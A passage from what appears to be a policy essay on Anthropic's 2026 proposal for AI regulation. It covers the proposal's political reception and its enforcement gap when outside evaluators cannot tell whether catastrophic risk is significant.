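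The proposal's prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Rivals have reason to be wary of rules drafted by a competitor, especially if those rules match its existing practices. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats, who will control Congress from January, have called for legislation, but President Trump has dismissed such calls.

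If Congress does act, it will have to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In its June proposal, Anthropic suggested letting an agency fine a developer or stop it from releasing further models if required reports were missing, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. These provisions would enforce the burden of production, so a company could no longer benefit from submitting too little evidence. But if the reports were complete and the evaluator competent, the agency could act only if the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It would have no grounds to intervene if the evaluator honestly reported that nobody could tell whether the risk was significant.
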